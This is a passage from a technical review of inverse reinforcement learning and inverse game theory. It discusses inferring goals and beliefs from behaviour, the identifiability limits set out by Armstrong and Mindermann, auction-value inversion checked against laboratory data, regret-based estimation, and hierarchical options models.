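A completely flat profit function would also have a suboptimality loss of zero. Feik and colleagues suggest requiring non-negative parameters that sum to one, but, like Kuleshov and Schrijvers's similar rule, this still allows a flat function, because the observer could set the highest price buyers would pay equal to the cost of production and everything else to zero. The advantage over slopes also disappears when a player's utility is linear in the player's own action, because extending the slope in a straight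 line is then exact. This is true of the parking driver, whose average utility is linear in how often he pays. The simulated noise was also random, so it tended to average out over many observations, but a persistent mistake would not.

### Players who misjudge one another

A firm might cut its prices every season because it wrongly expects its rival to cut first. An observer who assumes that the two firms understand each other will conclude that the firm prefers low prices. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, try to infer players' misunderstandings of each other along with their goals.

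In this model, each agent knows its own goal and has an estimate of every other agent's goal. It computes an equilibrium of the game it believes it is in and plays its part in it. The agents may believe they are in different games, so their combined actions may not be an equilibrium of any of those games. A *level-2* observer looks for the goals and estimates that make the recorded actions most likely. With ten agents, she must infer 100 quantities, while a *level-1* observer, who assumes the agents know one another's goals, must infer ten.

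Khan and colleagues simulated two cars on a two-lane road, both aiming for the middle of the same lane. When each driver knew where the other was heading, the lane change went smoothly. Large errors about the other's target often led to a deadlock. In a run where the deadlock eventually resolved, the level-1 and level-2 observers both ended up with the right targets for both cars, so the level-2 observer's only advantage was that it could explain the delay.

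She reached that explanation late. During the deadlock, she wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming for the centre of the road. The centre was also the algorithm's starting guess for every quantity, so the algorithm had apparently learned little from the deadlock. When the second car began to move across, her estimate of what its driver believed quickly became correct. Her estimate of the first driver's belief moved towards the correct value but didn't reach it, because once the cars had separated, that belief no longer affected how anyone drove.

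For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Khan and colleagues also bound the error of a level-1 observer. A single matrix describes the equilibrium conditions of such a game. Let $M$ be the matrix for the agents' true goals, $M_i$ the matrix for the game that agent $i$ believes in, and $z_i$ the solution that agent $i$ computes from it. Half the squared distance between the actual moves and the best level-1 prediction is at most

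$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}(M_i-M)}{\sigma_{\min}(M)}\,\lVert z_i\rVert\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector of length one. The bound is zero if nobody misjudges anybody and grows roughly with the square of the misjudgements.

Khan and colleagues also state a lower bound, meant to show that a level-1 observer must make some error when the agents' beliefs differ. The proof does not seem to establish this. It treats an average of the games the agents believe in as the observer's best choice, but she only has to match each agent's own moves. Another game may match them all, as the paper's opening example suggests. In that example, two drivers who are stuck in their lanes because each misreads the other look just like two drivers who want to stay where they are. A level-1 observer could fit the drivers'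 behavior well and be wrong about both goals, so a good fit does not show that the players understood each other.

The level-2 observer's search is also harder, because her loss is not convex. In one small game, two guesses have losses of 0.061 and 0.603, but the guess halfway between them has a loss of 0.404, which is higher than the average of the two, 0.332. An algorithm that only takes steps that lower the loss can therefore stop at a wrong explanation.

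Allowing for mistaken beliefs also increases the number of explanations that fit. In *Hypergame Rationalisability*, Trencsenyi (2025) searches for beliefs that make apparently irrational play rational, using *hypergames*, in which each player has a private version of the game. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, which is the price game with "cooperate" for the high price and "defect" for the low one. Each player can be selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative, and has a belief about which of these the other is. If both players cooperate and each thinks mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, 16 combinations of attitudes and beliefs fit. Neither player is selfish or hostile in any of them, but whether each is altruistic or cooperative varies, as does what each thinks of the other.

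Historical knowledge can narrow the choice. In Trencsenyi's model of the fall of France in 1940, based on an earlier analysis by Bennett and Dando, the French command considered reinforcing either the Maginot Line or the north. The Germans attacked through the Ardennes, which the French had not considered. He finds that the attack was rational only if the Germans believed the French would reinforce the north. This agrees with Bennett and Dando's suggestion that the Germans had intelligence about the French plan. He could narrow the explanation to one belief only because he had fixed the payoffs and the French view of the game in advance.

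### A chess player who loses

So far we have assumed that the players act rationally on their beliefs, apart from some noise. Suppose instead that the observer doesn't know how a player falls short of rationality. She watches a man lose game after game of chess. He may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and choose his moves accordingly, like a father who lets his young daughter beat him.

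Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of two things. One is a reward function $R$, and the other is a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the player's skill, biases and blunders. The observer knows the policy $\pi$, even perfectly, and looks for a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. At least five kinds of pair fit the chess player:

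| What he wants | How he chooses his moves |
|---|---|
| To win | By planning badly |
| To lose | By planning as a bad player would for the opposite goal |
| Nothing | He makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To make exactly these moves | He picks the move he likes best |
| To avoid making exactly these moves | He picks the move he likes least |

The second row comes from a general construction. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each goal as $p$ would treat its opposite, so $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)$, so the pairs $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ always produce the same moves. The third row shows that the record doesn't restrict the reward at all, because a planner that ignores the reward can be paired with any reward.

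The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help him. Suppose a coach can make him win or make him lose, and the result is worth 1 to him if he wants it and −1 if he doesn't. A coach who guesses wrong leaves him 2 worse off than he could have been. A coach who tosses a coin leaves him 1 worse off on average, whichever result he wants, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. More generally, without knowledge of the reward, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017.

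Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair would not select the one that people would consider reasonable. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy with one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table are close to this limit because they need only the policy and a few instructions. They argue that the reasonable pair is more complex because it also has to separate the player's mistakes from his preferences.

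This last step is the weakest. The shortest program for the man's moves may well be "try to win, look two moves ahead, and overlook knights", since a list of his moves in every possible position would be far longer. The last three pairs would then have to contain that program too, which would make them slightly longer than the reasonable pair. A similar construction would also seem to undermine physics, because "there was nothing at the start, and the laws list everything that happened" fits every observation. Most physicists would not give up on simple laws because of that. But this objection to the last step works only if the shortest program contains something like a goal and a planner, which nobody has shown for human behavior as a whole.

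The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because a planner that maximises a score and one that minimises a cost can be equally short programs. Even if the observer found the shortest program that produces the man's moves, and its planner minimised some number, she would still have to decide whether that number represented something he was trying to avoid or something he wanted and was bad at getting.

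### What further assumptions can do

Seeing the agent in several environments helped Cao and colleagues' observer, but she also knew the formula for the agent's mistakes. Without such a formula, the ambiguity remains, because $-p(-R)=p(R)$ holds in every environment. For example, if the man also loses at draughts, both explanations fit that too.

An easy choice can still be evidence of what a player wants. Suppose the observer offers the player two buttons that end the game at once, one with a win and one with a loss, and he presses the one for a win. To maintain that he wants to lose, she must suppose that he gets even this choice backwards. Almost anyone would reject that explanation, but rejecting it requires assuming that people usually get very simple choices right.

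Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because observation alone cannot establish them. They point out that people often call one another irrational and often agree about it, so people must share some of these assumptions. The quantal response formula is another assumption of this kind. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore still possible under this argument, but a method's answer depends partly on what its designer assumed about mistakes.

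Evidence about the planner can come from outside the games. Suppose tests show that the man looks two moves ahead. If he wants to win, he should miss threats three moves away and catch most of the nearer ones. A father who loses on purpose has no particular reason to blunder in that pattern. In work that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This can succeed when the observer's list of possible biases includes the true one and excludes reversed planners.

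Even a perfect model of the player's brain would not remove the need for such a list. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum whether such a model would help, and guessed that it would not without a function that took the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. That seems right, because a brain model might show that the man's hand moves before he has finished checking for threats, but somebody would still have to classify that as haste rather than a wish to lose.

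*Demonstrators of known quality* are the subject of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The observer watches several people perform a task, none of them perfectly, and knows for each a limit $\epsilon$ on how far they fall short of the best policy. Write $d$ for the share of discounted time that a person spends in each state taking each action, so that $r\cdot d$ is the person's average reward. A reward $r$ is feasible for that person if

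$$\max_{d'}\,r\cdot d'-r\cdot d\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

The observer keeps only the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues also give conditions under which every remaining reward makes the truly best policy optimal, even though no demonstrator followed it.

In one test, demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals that could shorten the trip, and each knew how to use only one portal. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model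 learned from them to score answers. It scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. With the maximum-entropy method, the average was 32 per cent, worse than guessing.

The limits on quality do not achieve this by themselves. Suppose two shortcuts are each worth 1 to whoever takes them. One demonstrator takes only the shortcut by the river and the other takes only the one through the woods, so the observer knows that each got 1 less than the best possible total. The true values fit this record, but so does a value of −1 for both shortcuts, since each demonstrator would then have lost 1 by taking one. Kim and colleagues choose among the feasible rewards by maximising the demonstrators' average advantage over a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse. If the baseline takes neither shortcut, this rule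 selects the true values.

It would also help with the chess player to assume only that he gets what he wants more often than he would by moving at random. If he loses to club players but beats an opponent who moves at random, he wants to win. If he loses even to the random opponent, he probably wants to lose. This assumption is much weaker than assuming near-perfect play, and it is enough to infer whether he prefers winning or losing, though not the details of his preferences.

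The limits can also be wrong. If the observer sets $\epsilon$ too low, she may exclude the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. This check requires an independent way to recognise good performance.

### Small errors in the assumptions

The observer has to assume something about the planner, so it matters how accurate that assumption must be. Virk and colleagues' simulations showed that a wrong value of $\lambda$ mostly distorts the scale of the inferred utilities. A slightly wrong discount factor can do more harm.

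Suppose a firm cares only about profit and has a discount factor of 0.98 per week. A campaign against its rival would earn it 1 in every later week, which is worth $0.98/0.02=49$ today. If the campaign also costs 49, the firm is indifferent and sometimes goes ahead. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 values the same gains at $0.99/0.01=99$. To explain why the firm doesn't always go ahead, she has to conclude that it dislikes such campaigns by an amount worth 50. She would then wrongly predict that the firm would turn down a free campaign that earned it 40 the following week.

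Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how an agent's policy may differ from each of the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. None of these models is robust in general to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a very mild mistake in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that every small mistake causes a large error. In the example, the error is large because the gains last so long. If they had lasted a single week, the same mistake would have changed the value of the campaign by about 1 per cent.

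## How accurate are the inferred utilities when the truth is known?

Checking an inferred utility requires knowing the true one. Researchers know it in simulations, but most simulations described so far generated the play from the same model that the inference method assumed. In real markets, such as the Spanish electricity market, nobody knows the true utilities.

In laboratory auctions, the bidders are real people and the experimenter knows their values. For example, the experimenter tells a participant that an object is worth \$24 to her and, if she wins, pays her \$24 minus her bid. The experimenter can then estimate her value from the bids alone and compare the estimate with \$24.

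### From bids to values

In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. A bidder who bids her full value gains nothing by winning, so she bids less, weighing a larger profit against a smaller chance of winning.

Suppose there are $n$ bidders, whose values come independently from the same distribution. Let $G(b)$ be the probability that any one rival bids less than $b$, and let $g(b)$ be the density of bids at $b$, which is the rate at which $G$ rises there. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ expects a profit of

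$$(v-b)\,G(b)^{n-1}.$$

If she raises her bid slightly, she pays more whenever she wins, which costs her $G(b)^{n-1}$ per extra dollar. She also wins more often, which gains her $(v-b)(n-1)G(b)^{n-2}g(b)$. At her best bid the cost and the gain are equal, and solving for $v$ gives

$$v=b+\frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}.$$

The observer can estimate everything on the right from a record of bids, without computing an equilibrium or knowing the distribution of values in advance. *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortaçsu, 2003) credits Elyakime, Laffont, Loisel and Vuong (1994) with first using this inversion, and Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) with developing it further.

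If bids are spread evenly between \$0 and \$20, then $G(b)=b/20$ and $g(b)=1/20$, so $G/g$ is $b$. With three bidders, $v=b+b/2=1.5b$, so a bid of \$16 implies a value of \$24. This matches equilibrium play, in which bidders whose values are spread evenly between \$0 and \$30 each bid two-thirds of their value. With six bidders, they bid five-sixths of their value, so the observer multiplies each bid by 1.2.

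The inversion gives a single answer where most inverse problems leave many because it assumes nearly all of the utility function. Losing is worth zero, winning is worth $v-b$ and the unit is the dollar, so only $v$ is unknown. If the observer is less sure of the rest, the ambiguity returns. Suppose the bidder's utility from a profit of $x$ is $x^\theta$. When $\theta$ is less than 1 she is averse to risk, and bids more to make winning likelier. The same steps then give

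$$v=b+\theta\,\frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}.$$

In the three-bidder example, a bid of \$16 implies a value of \$24 if $\theta=1$ but \$20 if $\theta=0.5$.

### Students who bid too much

Bajari and Hortaçsu applied several models to bids from an experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin published in 1989. Eighteen MBA students received values drawn uniformly from \$0 to \$30. For each value, they submitted one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six. After each auction, the experimenters wrote all the bids and values on a blackboard.

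The students bid more than the equilibrium predicts. With three bidders they bid about 81 per cent of their values on average instead of 67, and with six about 87 per cent instead of 83. The basic formula infers values by multiplying these bids by roughly 1.5 and 1.2, so it should overstate values by about 22 per cent with three bidders and 4 per cent with six. Bajari and Hortaçsu found that with three bidders the formula did produce many values between \$30 and \$40, although no student had a value above \$30.

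Compared with the equilibrium bid, these mistakes reduced the students' expected profit by an average of 36 cents per auction with three bidders and 5 cents with six. A student with a value of \$24 who bid \$4 too much lost about a dollar on average. A method that assumes exact optimisation can therefore infer a value that is far off even when the bidder's mistake cost little.

To compare the models, Bajari and Hortaçsu measured how far each estimated distribution of values was from the true one. For every dollar amount, they took the difference between the estimated share of values below it and the true share. The averages were:

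| Model of the bidders | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, all alike | 0.107 | 0.039 |
| Risk-neutral, each bidder different | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Risk-averse, with $\theta=0.5$ | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Quantal response | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Learning from past bids | 0.132 | 0.050 |

The risk-averse model came closest on this measure. Judged by the largest difference instead of the average, the second model did best with three bidders (0.054, against 0.095 for the risk-averse model) and the first did best with six (0.051, against 0.067).

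With three bidders, $\theta=0.5$ works because it lowers the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.25, and 1.25 times 81 per cent is very nearly the true value. But Bajari and Hortaçsu had set $\theta$ by hand, using a figure typical of earlier experiments in which researchers knew the values. When they estimated each student's $\theta$ from the bids alone, most of the estimates in two of the three sessions were negative, which would mean that those students preferred less profit to more.

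Even when calculated from the true values, the students' risk aversion ($1-\theta$) was not stable. It averaged about 0.53 with three bidders and 0.22 with six, although the same students were bidding with the same values. So assuming $\theta=0.5$ offsets the overbidding but may not explain it. Bajari and Hortaçsu suggest that some students may have enjoyed winning. If so, the assigned value was only part of what winning was worth to those students, and an estimate above it was not entirely wrong. An experimenter knows how much she pays for a win, but she can't be sure that participants care only about the payment.

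The second model allows for differences between students by estimating a separate distribution of bids for each of them, which requires many bids from every person. Bajari and Hortaçsu preferred this model in 2003 because it did not need a value of $\theta$ from outside. It still put one student's values about 23 per cent too high. The version of the article that Bajari and Hortaçsu published in 2005 came down in favour of the risk-averse model, according to Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*

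Quantal response did badly in both cases. With three bidders it estimated the highest possible value at about \$38 instead of \$30, and with six it estimated the lowest at about \$8 instead of zero. Its formula predicts that bidders will often make mistakes that lose them little money. In a six-bidder equilibrium, a \$5 bid wins about once in 3,000 auctions, so a student with a value of \$6 would lose almost nothing by choosing a low bid at random. But the students bid close to their values even when they had hardly any chance of winning. Graded mistakes are very informative in theory, but they were misleading here because the students' mistakes did not follow the assumed formula.

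In a different experiment, Chernomaz and Yoshimoto estimated attitudes to risk, instead of assuming them, by having the same students bid in more than one game. Undergraduates at Ohio State University bid in groups of three. First each student bid alone. Then two became partners and made a single bid based on the higher of their two values, while the third kept the same value but faced a different set of rivals. Because the third student's value had not changed, any change in that student's bid was evidence of how the student weighed profit against the chance of winning.

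The risk-neutral model again overstated the values. With more flexible models of risk aversion, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated distribution of values from the true one. That is encouraging, though a test on a fairly small sample can miss a moderate error. The test also compares only distributions, so it would not detect a swap of two bidders' estimated values.

### Bidders who are still learning

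The inversion assumes that bidders already know the competition they face. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that, over a long run of auctions, a bidder does nearly as well as she would have done by repeating the single bid that was best in hindsight. Her *regret* is the shortfall. Many simple learning rules keep regret low without any knowledge of the other bidders, and players in a Nash equilibrium have no regret.

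The study examines auctions for advertising space beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine ranks them by their bids, adjusted by a score for each advertiser. An advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The observer knows the bids and the rules, so she can work out how many clicks any other bid would have brought and what they would have cost.

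Let $\Delta P(b')$ and $\Delta C(b')$ be the change in clicks and in cost if the advertiser had always bid $b'$. A value per click $v$ and a regret $\epsilon$ are consistent with the record when

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\;\le\;\Delta C(b')+\epsilon\quad\text{for every alternative bid } b'.$$

Suppose a steady higher bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks in a week for another \$60, while a steady lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved \$40. If the advertiser has no regret, the first comparison implies that a click is worth at most \$3 and the second that it is worth at least \$4, so no value fits. With a regret of \$6.67, only a value of \$3.33 fits. With a regret of \$20, any value from \$2 to \$4 fits. On a graph, the consistent pairs of value and regret form a convex wedge that widens as the permitted regret grows.

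Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data. Under mild conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks at the rate $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of sampled auctions. Earlier work that assumed an equilibrium achieved a rate of $N^{-1/3}$, which is faster only by a factor of $(\log N)^{1/3}$.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. These advertisers changed their bids up to several times an hour, which suggests that they used software. For each advertisement, the researchers picked the value that gave the smallest regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Average bids were around 60 per cent of the inferred values. About 30 per cent of the advertisements had either almost no regret or negative regret, which means that the changing bids did better than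 any fixed bid would have. The regrets of the other advertisements were spread fairly evenly up to about 40 per cent. The researchers interpret high regret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning.

This study did not measure how well the method recovers utilities or predicts behaviour. Microsoft did not know what a click was worth to its advertisers, so the accuracy of the 60 per cent figure depends on the assumption of low regret. The regret figures are also probably too low, because the method chooses the value that minimises an advertiser's regret, and regret at the true value can only be the same or greater.

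### A laboratory check

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on data from 120 participants, who played in 24 groups of five. Each group took part in one advertising auction per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. The five players in each group were randomly assigned values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. In half of the groups, players knew their values from the start. In the other half, they had to work them out from their earnings.

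Half of the groups played under the payment rule common among search engines. The others played under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. The players changed their bids more often as the session went on, even those who knew their values under the VCG rule and could have bid them throughout.

Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session as practice. For every whole-number value from 1 to 60, they computed how much regret a player with that value would have had, and chose the value with the least. They compared the result with methods that assume some form of equilibrium. The errors below are percentages of the true value, averaged in a way that gives large errors extra weight (the root mean square):

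| Payment rule | Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Least regret | 23.4 |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4 |
| Common rule | Least regret | 25.5 |
| Common rule | Best response to rivals' bids | 28.9 |
| Common rule | Full equilibrium | 30.6 |

Only the gap between the first and last methods for the common rule was significant at the 5 per cent level. The weaker assumption therefore did at least as well as the stronger ones. It also required only that the payoffs be computed correctly for the payment rule. The full-equilibrium method required altering the recorded bids in 87 per cent of auctions before any set of values would fit them.

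None of these errors is small. An observer who ignored the bids and guessed 33 for every player would have had an error of 30.7 per cent on the same measure. That guess uses the middle of the true range, which a real observer wouldn't know, and unlike the regret method it can't distinguish which players value a click more. Still, the comparison shows how much uncertainty remained after 750 auctions per player.

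Most of the error came from players with low values. Under the VCG rule, the regret method's error was around 40 per cent for players with a value of 21 and 13 per cent for those with a value of 45. Nisan and Noti also computed regret at the true values and found that players with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than half. A player with a low value does best by accepting a poor position, but these players kept bidding for better ones, so the method overestimated how much clicks were worth to them. Under the common rule, its estimates for players with the lowest value averaged nearly 29 coins instead of 21, or about 137 per cent of the true value.

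Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the overbidding came from the players' position in the game, not from differences between the people. Players with low values were still doing badly at the end of the session, so high regret is not a reliable sign that a player has just started learning. This is a milder form of the problem with the losing chess player.

Nisan and Noti reduced the errors considerably by dividing the estimate for each player by the average bias for players who usually ended up in the same position. But they calculated that bias from the true values, which an outside observer wouldn't know, so the improvement is an upper limit on what such an observer could achieve.

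Another correction uses only observable data. It averages all the possible values, giving more weight to those with less regret, instead of taking the value with the least regret. For players in poor positions, regret rises slowly below the least-regret value and quickly above it, so averaging lowers their estimates, which were too high. This significantly improved accuracy. A follow-up, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), makes the weights fall exponentially with regret, much as the probabilities of actions do in quantal response.

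### Recovering weights and predicting moves

*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) reports a newer test with two simulated drivers who meet at a crossing, where each can go or wait. Each driver's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and the task is to find the weights.

The comparison covers three methods. The first searches for weights under which the observed frequencies are approximately a correlated equilibrium. The second jointly estimates the weights and correlated equilibrium that make the observations most likely. The third models each driver as repeatedly responding to the other's last move, with worse mistakes being less likely, and fits the resulting long-run frequencies to the observed ones.

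In the first two experiments, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues measured recovery. They chose the true weights, computed a correlated equilibrium and drew up to 2,000 observations from it. These are the average errors in the weights with 2,000 observations:

| Method | Abstract game | Traffic game |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate correlated equilibrium | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Most likely correlated equilibrium | 0.084 | 0.017 |
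| Graded responses | 0.131 | 0.043 |

In the abstract game, each driver had two weights that summed to one, and assuming equal weights would have given an error of 0.15. Only the second method did much better, and even its error was 0.133 with 500 observations. In the traffic game, each driver had eight weights, one of which made up at least 90 per cent of the total. Setting every weight to zero would have given an error of 0.125, so the first method learned very little.

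The test favoured the second method, because the data came from the kind of equilibrium it assumes. More data may not always improve its estimates. In the abstract game, the frequencies of the four joint actions supply only three independent numbers, which the method uses to fit six unknowns (two payoff ratios and the four free weights in a mixture of five extreme equilibria). Many combinations can therefore fit equally well, and the one the search returns may depend partly on where it started.

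The other two experiments measured how well the methods predicted the drivers' moves. When a signal told the simulated drivers what to do, the second method predicted 86.4 per cent of moves correctly and the first 41.8 per cent. For drivers who acted independently in a traffic simulator, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues give a figure only for the graded-response method, which predicted 72.6 per cent correctly. They fitted that method twice, once with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 for both drivers and once with $\lambda$ estimated, which gave 1 for one driver and 3 for the other. The second fit matched the overall frequencies of the joint actions more closely, but both fits predicted the same percentage of moves correctly. That percentage alone therefore could not show whether one driver was more careful than the other.

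## How are long-range goals read from single actions?

In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched an agent make one move with coloured blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was building. A computer model named GenEA favoured the same arrangements as the participants, and about as strongly.

The participants had only two goals to choose between, whereas an observer of everyday behaviour usually has many more and can't see where one plan ends and the next begins. A man who turns left may have just decided to, or he may be halfway along a route he chose ten minutes ago. If the observer treats every turn as a fresh decision, she may look for reasons he never had.

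### Options the observer cannot see

An option has three parts: the states in which the agent can start it, the policy the agent then follows, and the probability of stopping in each state. "Drive to work" is an option that can start at home and stops at the office. A single action is also an option, and it always stops after one step.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models an agent who sometimes chooses worse options, but less often the worse they are, and who follows each chosen option until that option ends. The observer sees the states and actions but not the options. If she sees five steps, the agent may have chosen a new option before any of the last four, so there are $2^4=16$ ways to divide the steps into options. For 20 steps, there are 524,288 ways.

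To judge a possible reward function, with parameters $\theta$, she has to add up all the sequences of options that could have produced the record:

$$P(\theta\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\sum_{z}P(\text{actions}\mid z)\prod_{k}\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_\theta(s_k,z_k)\big)}{\sum_{o}\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_\theta(s_k,o)\big)}.$$

Here $z$ is one such sequence, $z_k$ is its $k$th option, and $s_k$ is the state in which that option began. $Q_\theta$ is the reward the agent can expect after starting an option in a given state, allowing for its own later mistakes. The fraction is the usual quantal response formula, applied to options instead of actions. $P(\text{actions}\mid z)$ is the probability that those options would produce exactly the observed actions, and $P(\theta)$ is the prior probability of the reward function.

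Cundy and Filan's procedure lists the sequences one by one, and they warn that the list can grow exponentially. But the observer can compute the sum without the list. Let $F_j$ be the total probability of every way of producing the first $j$ steps with an option ending at step $j$. To find $F_j$, she takes each earlier step $i$, multiplies $F_i$ by the probability that the agent then chose an option that produced steps $i+1$ to $j$ and stopped, and adds up the products. A record of 20 steps has only 210 pairs of start and end points, so this is quick if she knows the options, but she usually doesn't, and that is the harder problem.

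### A detour to work

A man walks to work each morning. The direct route is four blocks long, but he takes a route of five. Each block takes a minute to walk. Suppose that when he finds his way corner by corner, he picks the right street 60 per cent of the time, and a wrong street takes a minute and brings him back to the same corner. Every block after the first takes him $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, minutes on average. The direct route therefore takes 6 minutes on average and the detour 7.7. But if the detour is a habit, he makes no mistakes on it and arrives in 5 minutes.

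One morning the observer sees him walk the five blocks without a wrong turn. Either he cares only about time, or he also likes the places on the detour, enough to give up a minute for each block. Suppose he chooses between routes at his front door with $\lambda=1$ per minute. The probability of what she saw is then:

| Observer's model | He cares only about time | He likes the places | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
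| Flat: he chooses every turn separately | 2.1% | 12.5% | 6.1 |
| With the detour as an option | 70.2% | 94.1% | 1.3 |

Under the flat model, a man who cares only about time picks the detour on 16 per cent of mornings, and then takes four right turns in a row with probability 0.13. If he likes the places, he picks the detour on 97 per cent of mornings. In the model with options, he can take the five steps either by following the habit or by choosing every turn. If he cares only about time, following the habit contributes 69.6 percentage points to the probability of the five steps, and choosing every turn contributes 0.6.

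Five identical mornings favour the explanation that he likes those places by more than 8,000 to 1 under the flat model, and by about 4 to 1 under the model with options. An observer who initially thought that one person in 20 would like those places so much is now 99.8 per cent sure that he does if she uses the flat model, but only 19 per cent sure if she uses the model with options. She could learn more by giving him a map. The direct route would then take him 4 minutes, so he would have a reason to change his route unless he liked the places.

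Cundy and Filan describe a similar case, in which someone crosses a city by taxi because taxis have worked before and never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An observer who assumes this person compared every possible trip may conclude that they enjoy riding in taxis.

### A taxi driver and some Wikipedia readers

Cundy and Filan's first test uses a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. He picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and earns 20 for delivering the passenger to the right destination. Each move normally costs him 1, but up to five cells are free to enter, perhaps because they have little traffic or he enjoys driving there. The observer has to work out which cells are free. (Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million possible rewards. This seems to count the same cells in a different order as a different reward, since there are only 68,406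 distinct sets.)

The driver has practised routes to two cells near the landmarks but not to the landmarks themselves. For example, he may know the way to his workplace, next door to a landmark, and go there before doubling back. When the observer knew about these routes, her method kept assigning a high probability to the true reward as she saw more trips. The flat method assigned it a lower and lower probability, because each trip repeated a detour that the method could not explain.

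In a harder version, the observer knew only that the driver had at most three practised routes, each ending in one of 16 cells, which left 697 possible sets of routes. After five trips, the method with options gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the flat method gave it less than 0.03. These figures are for the correct value of $\lambda$, and Cundy and Filan generated the trips with the same kind of planner that the method with options assumes. The result therefore shows that options can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that people have them.

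Cundy and Filan's second test uses real people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The game assigns the target, so the researchers know each player's goal. They gave their model options for reaching the pages that players visited most often, such as "United States" and "Europe". The model fit best with about 150 of these. The modelled player chose between options rather erratically ($\lambda=0.4$) but followed the chosen option reliably ($\lambda=3$).

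The observer sees a player's first few clicks and has to tell the real target from another page equally far from the current one. Guessing would be right half the time. The flat model was right 62 per cent of the time on average and the model with options 66 per cent, about the same as an earlier method by West and Leskovec that compares the text of articles. Their best method, which uses features designed by hand, did better.

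The options helped much more with predicting clicks than with identifying the goal, and they halved the log-loss for clicks on the games used for fitting. One likely reason is that a player may head for "United States" whatever the target is, so an option can explain a click without helping much to identify the goal. Cundy and Filan also left out every game in which a player used the back button, and those are probably the games in which players changed their plans most often.

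Finding the options is the main obstacle to solving larger problems. A driver with four possible moves in each of 25 cells has $4^{25}$, or about $10^{15}$, fixed routines, and he might use any set of them. Cundy and Filan say their simple random search would not work even for the 150 unknown options needed for Wikispeedia.

### Splitting a demonstration into segments

Another approach is to find the points where one part of a task ends and the next begins. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes an early version by Michini and How, who split a demonstration into subtasks and gave each one a simple reward for reaching a subgoal.

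*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) finds subgoals from changes in motion. Its algorithm approximates a demonstrator's movement as a series of linear motions and marks each point where one changes to the next. It keeps the points that occur at similar places and times across several demonstrations, and treats each cluster of these points as a subgoal. In a simulated parking task, it found two intermediate subgoals from five demonstrations: bringing the car into position, and turning it to the right angle before reversing.

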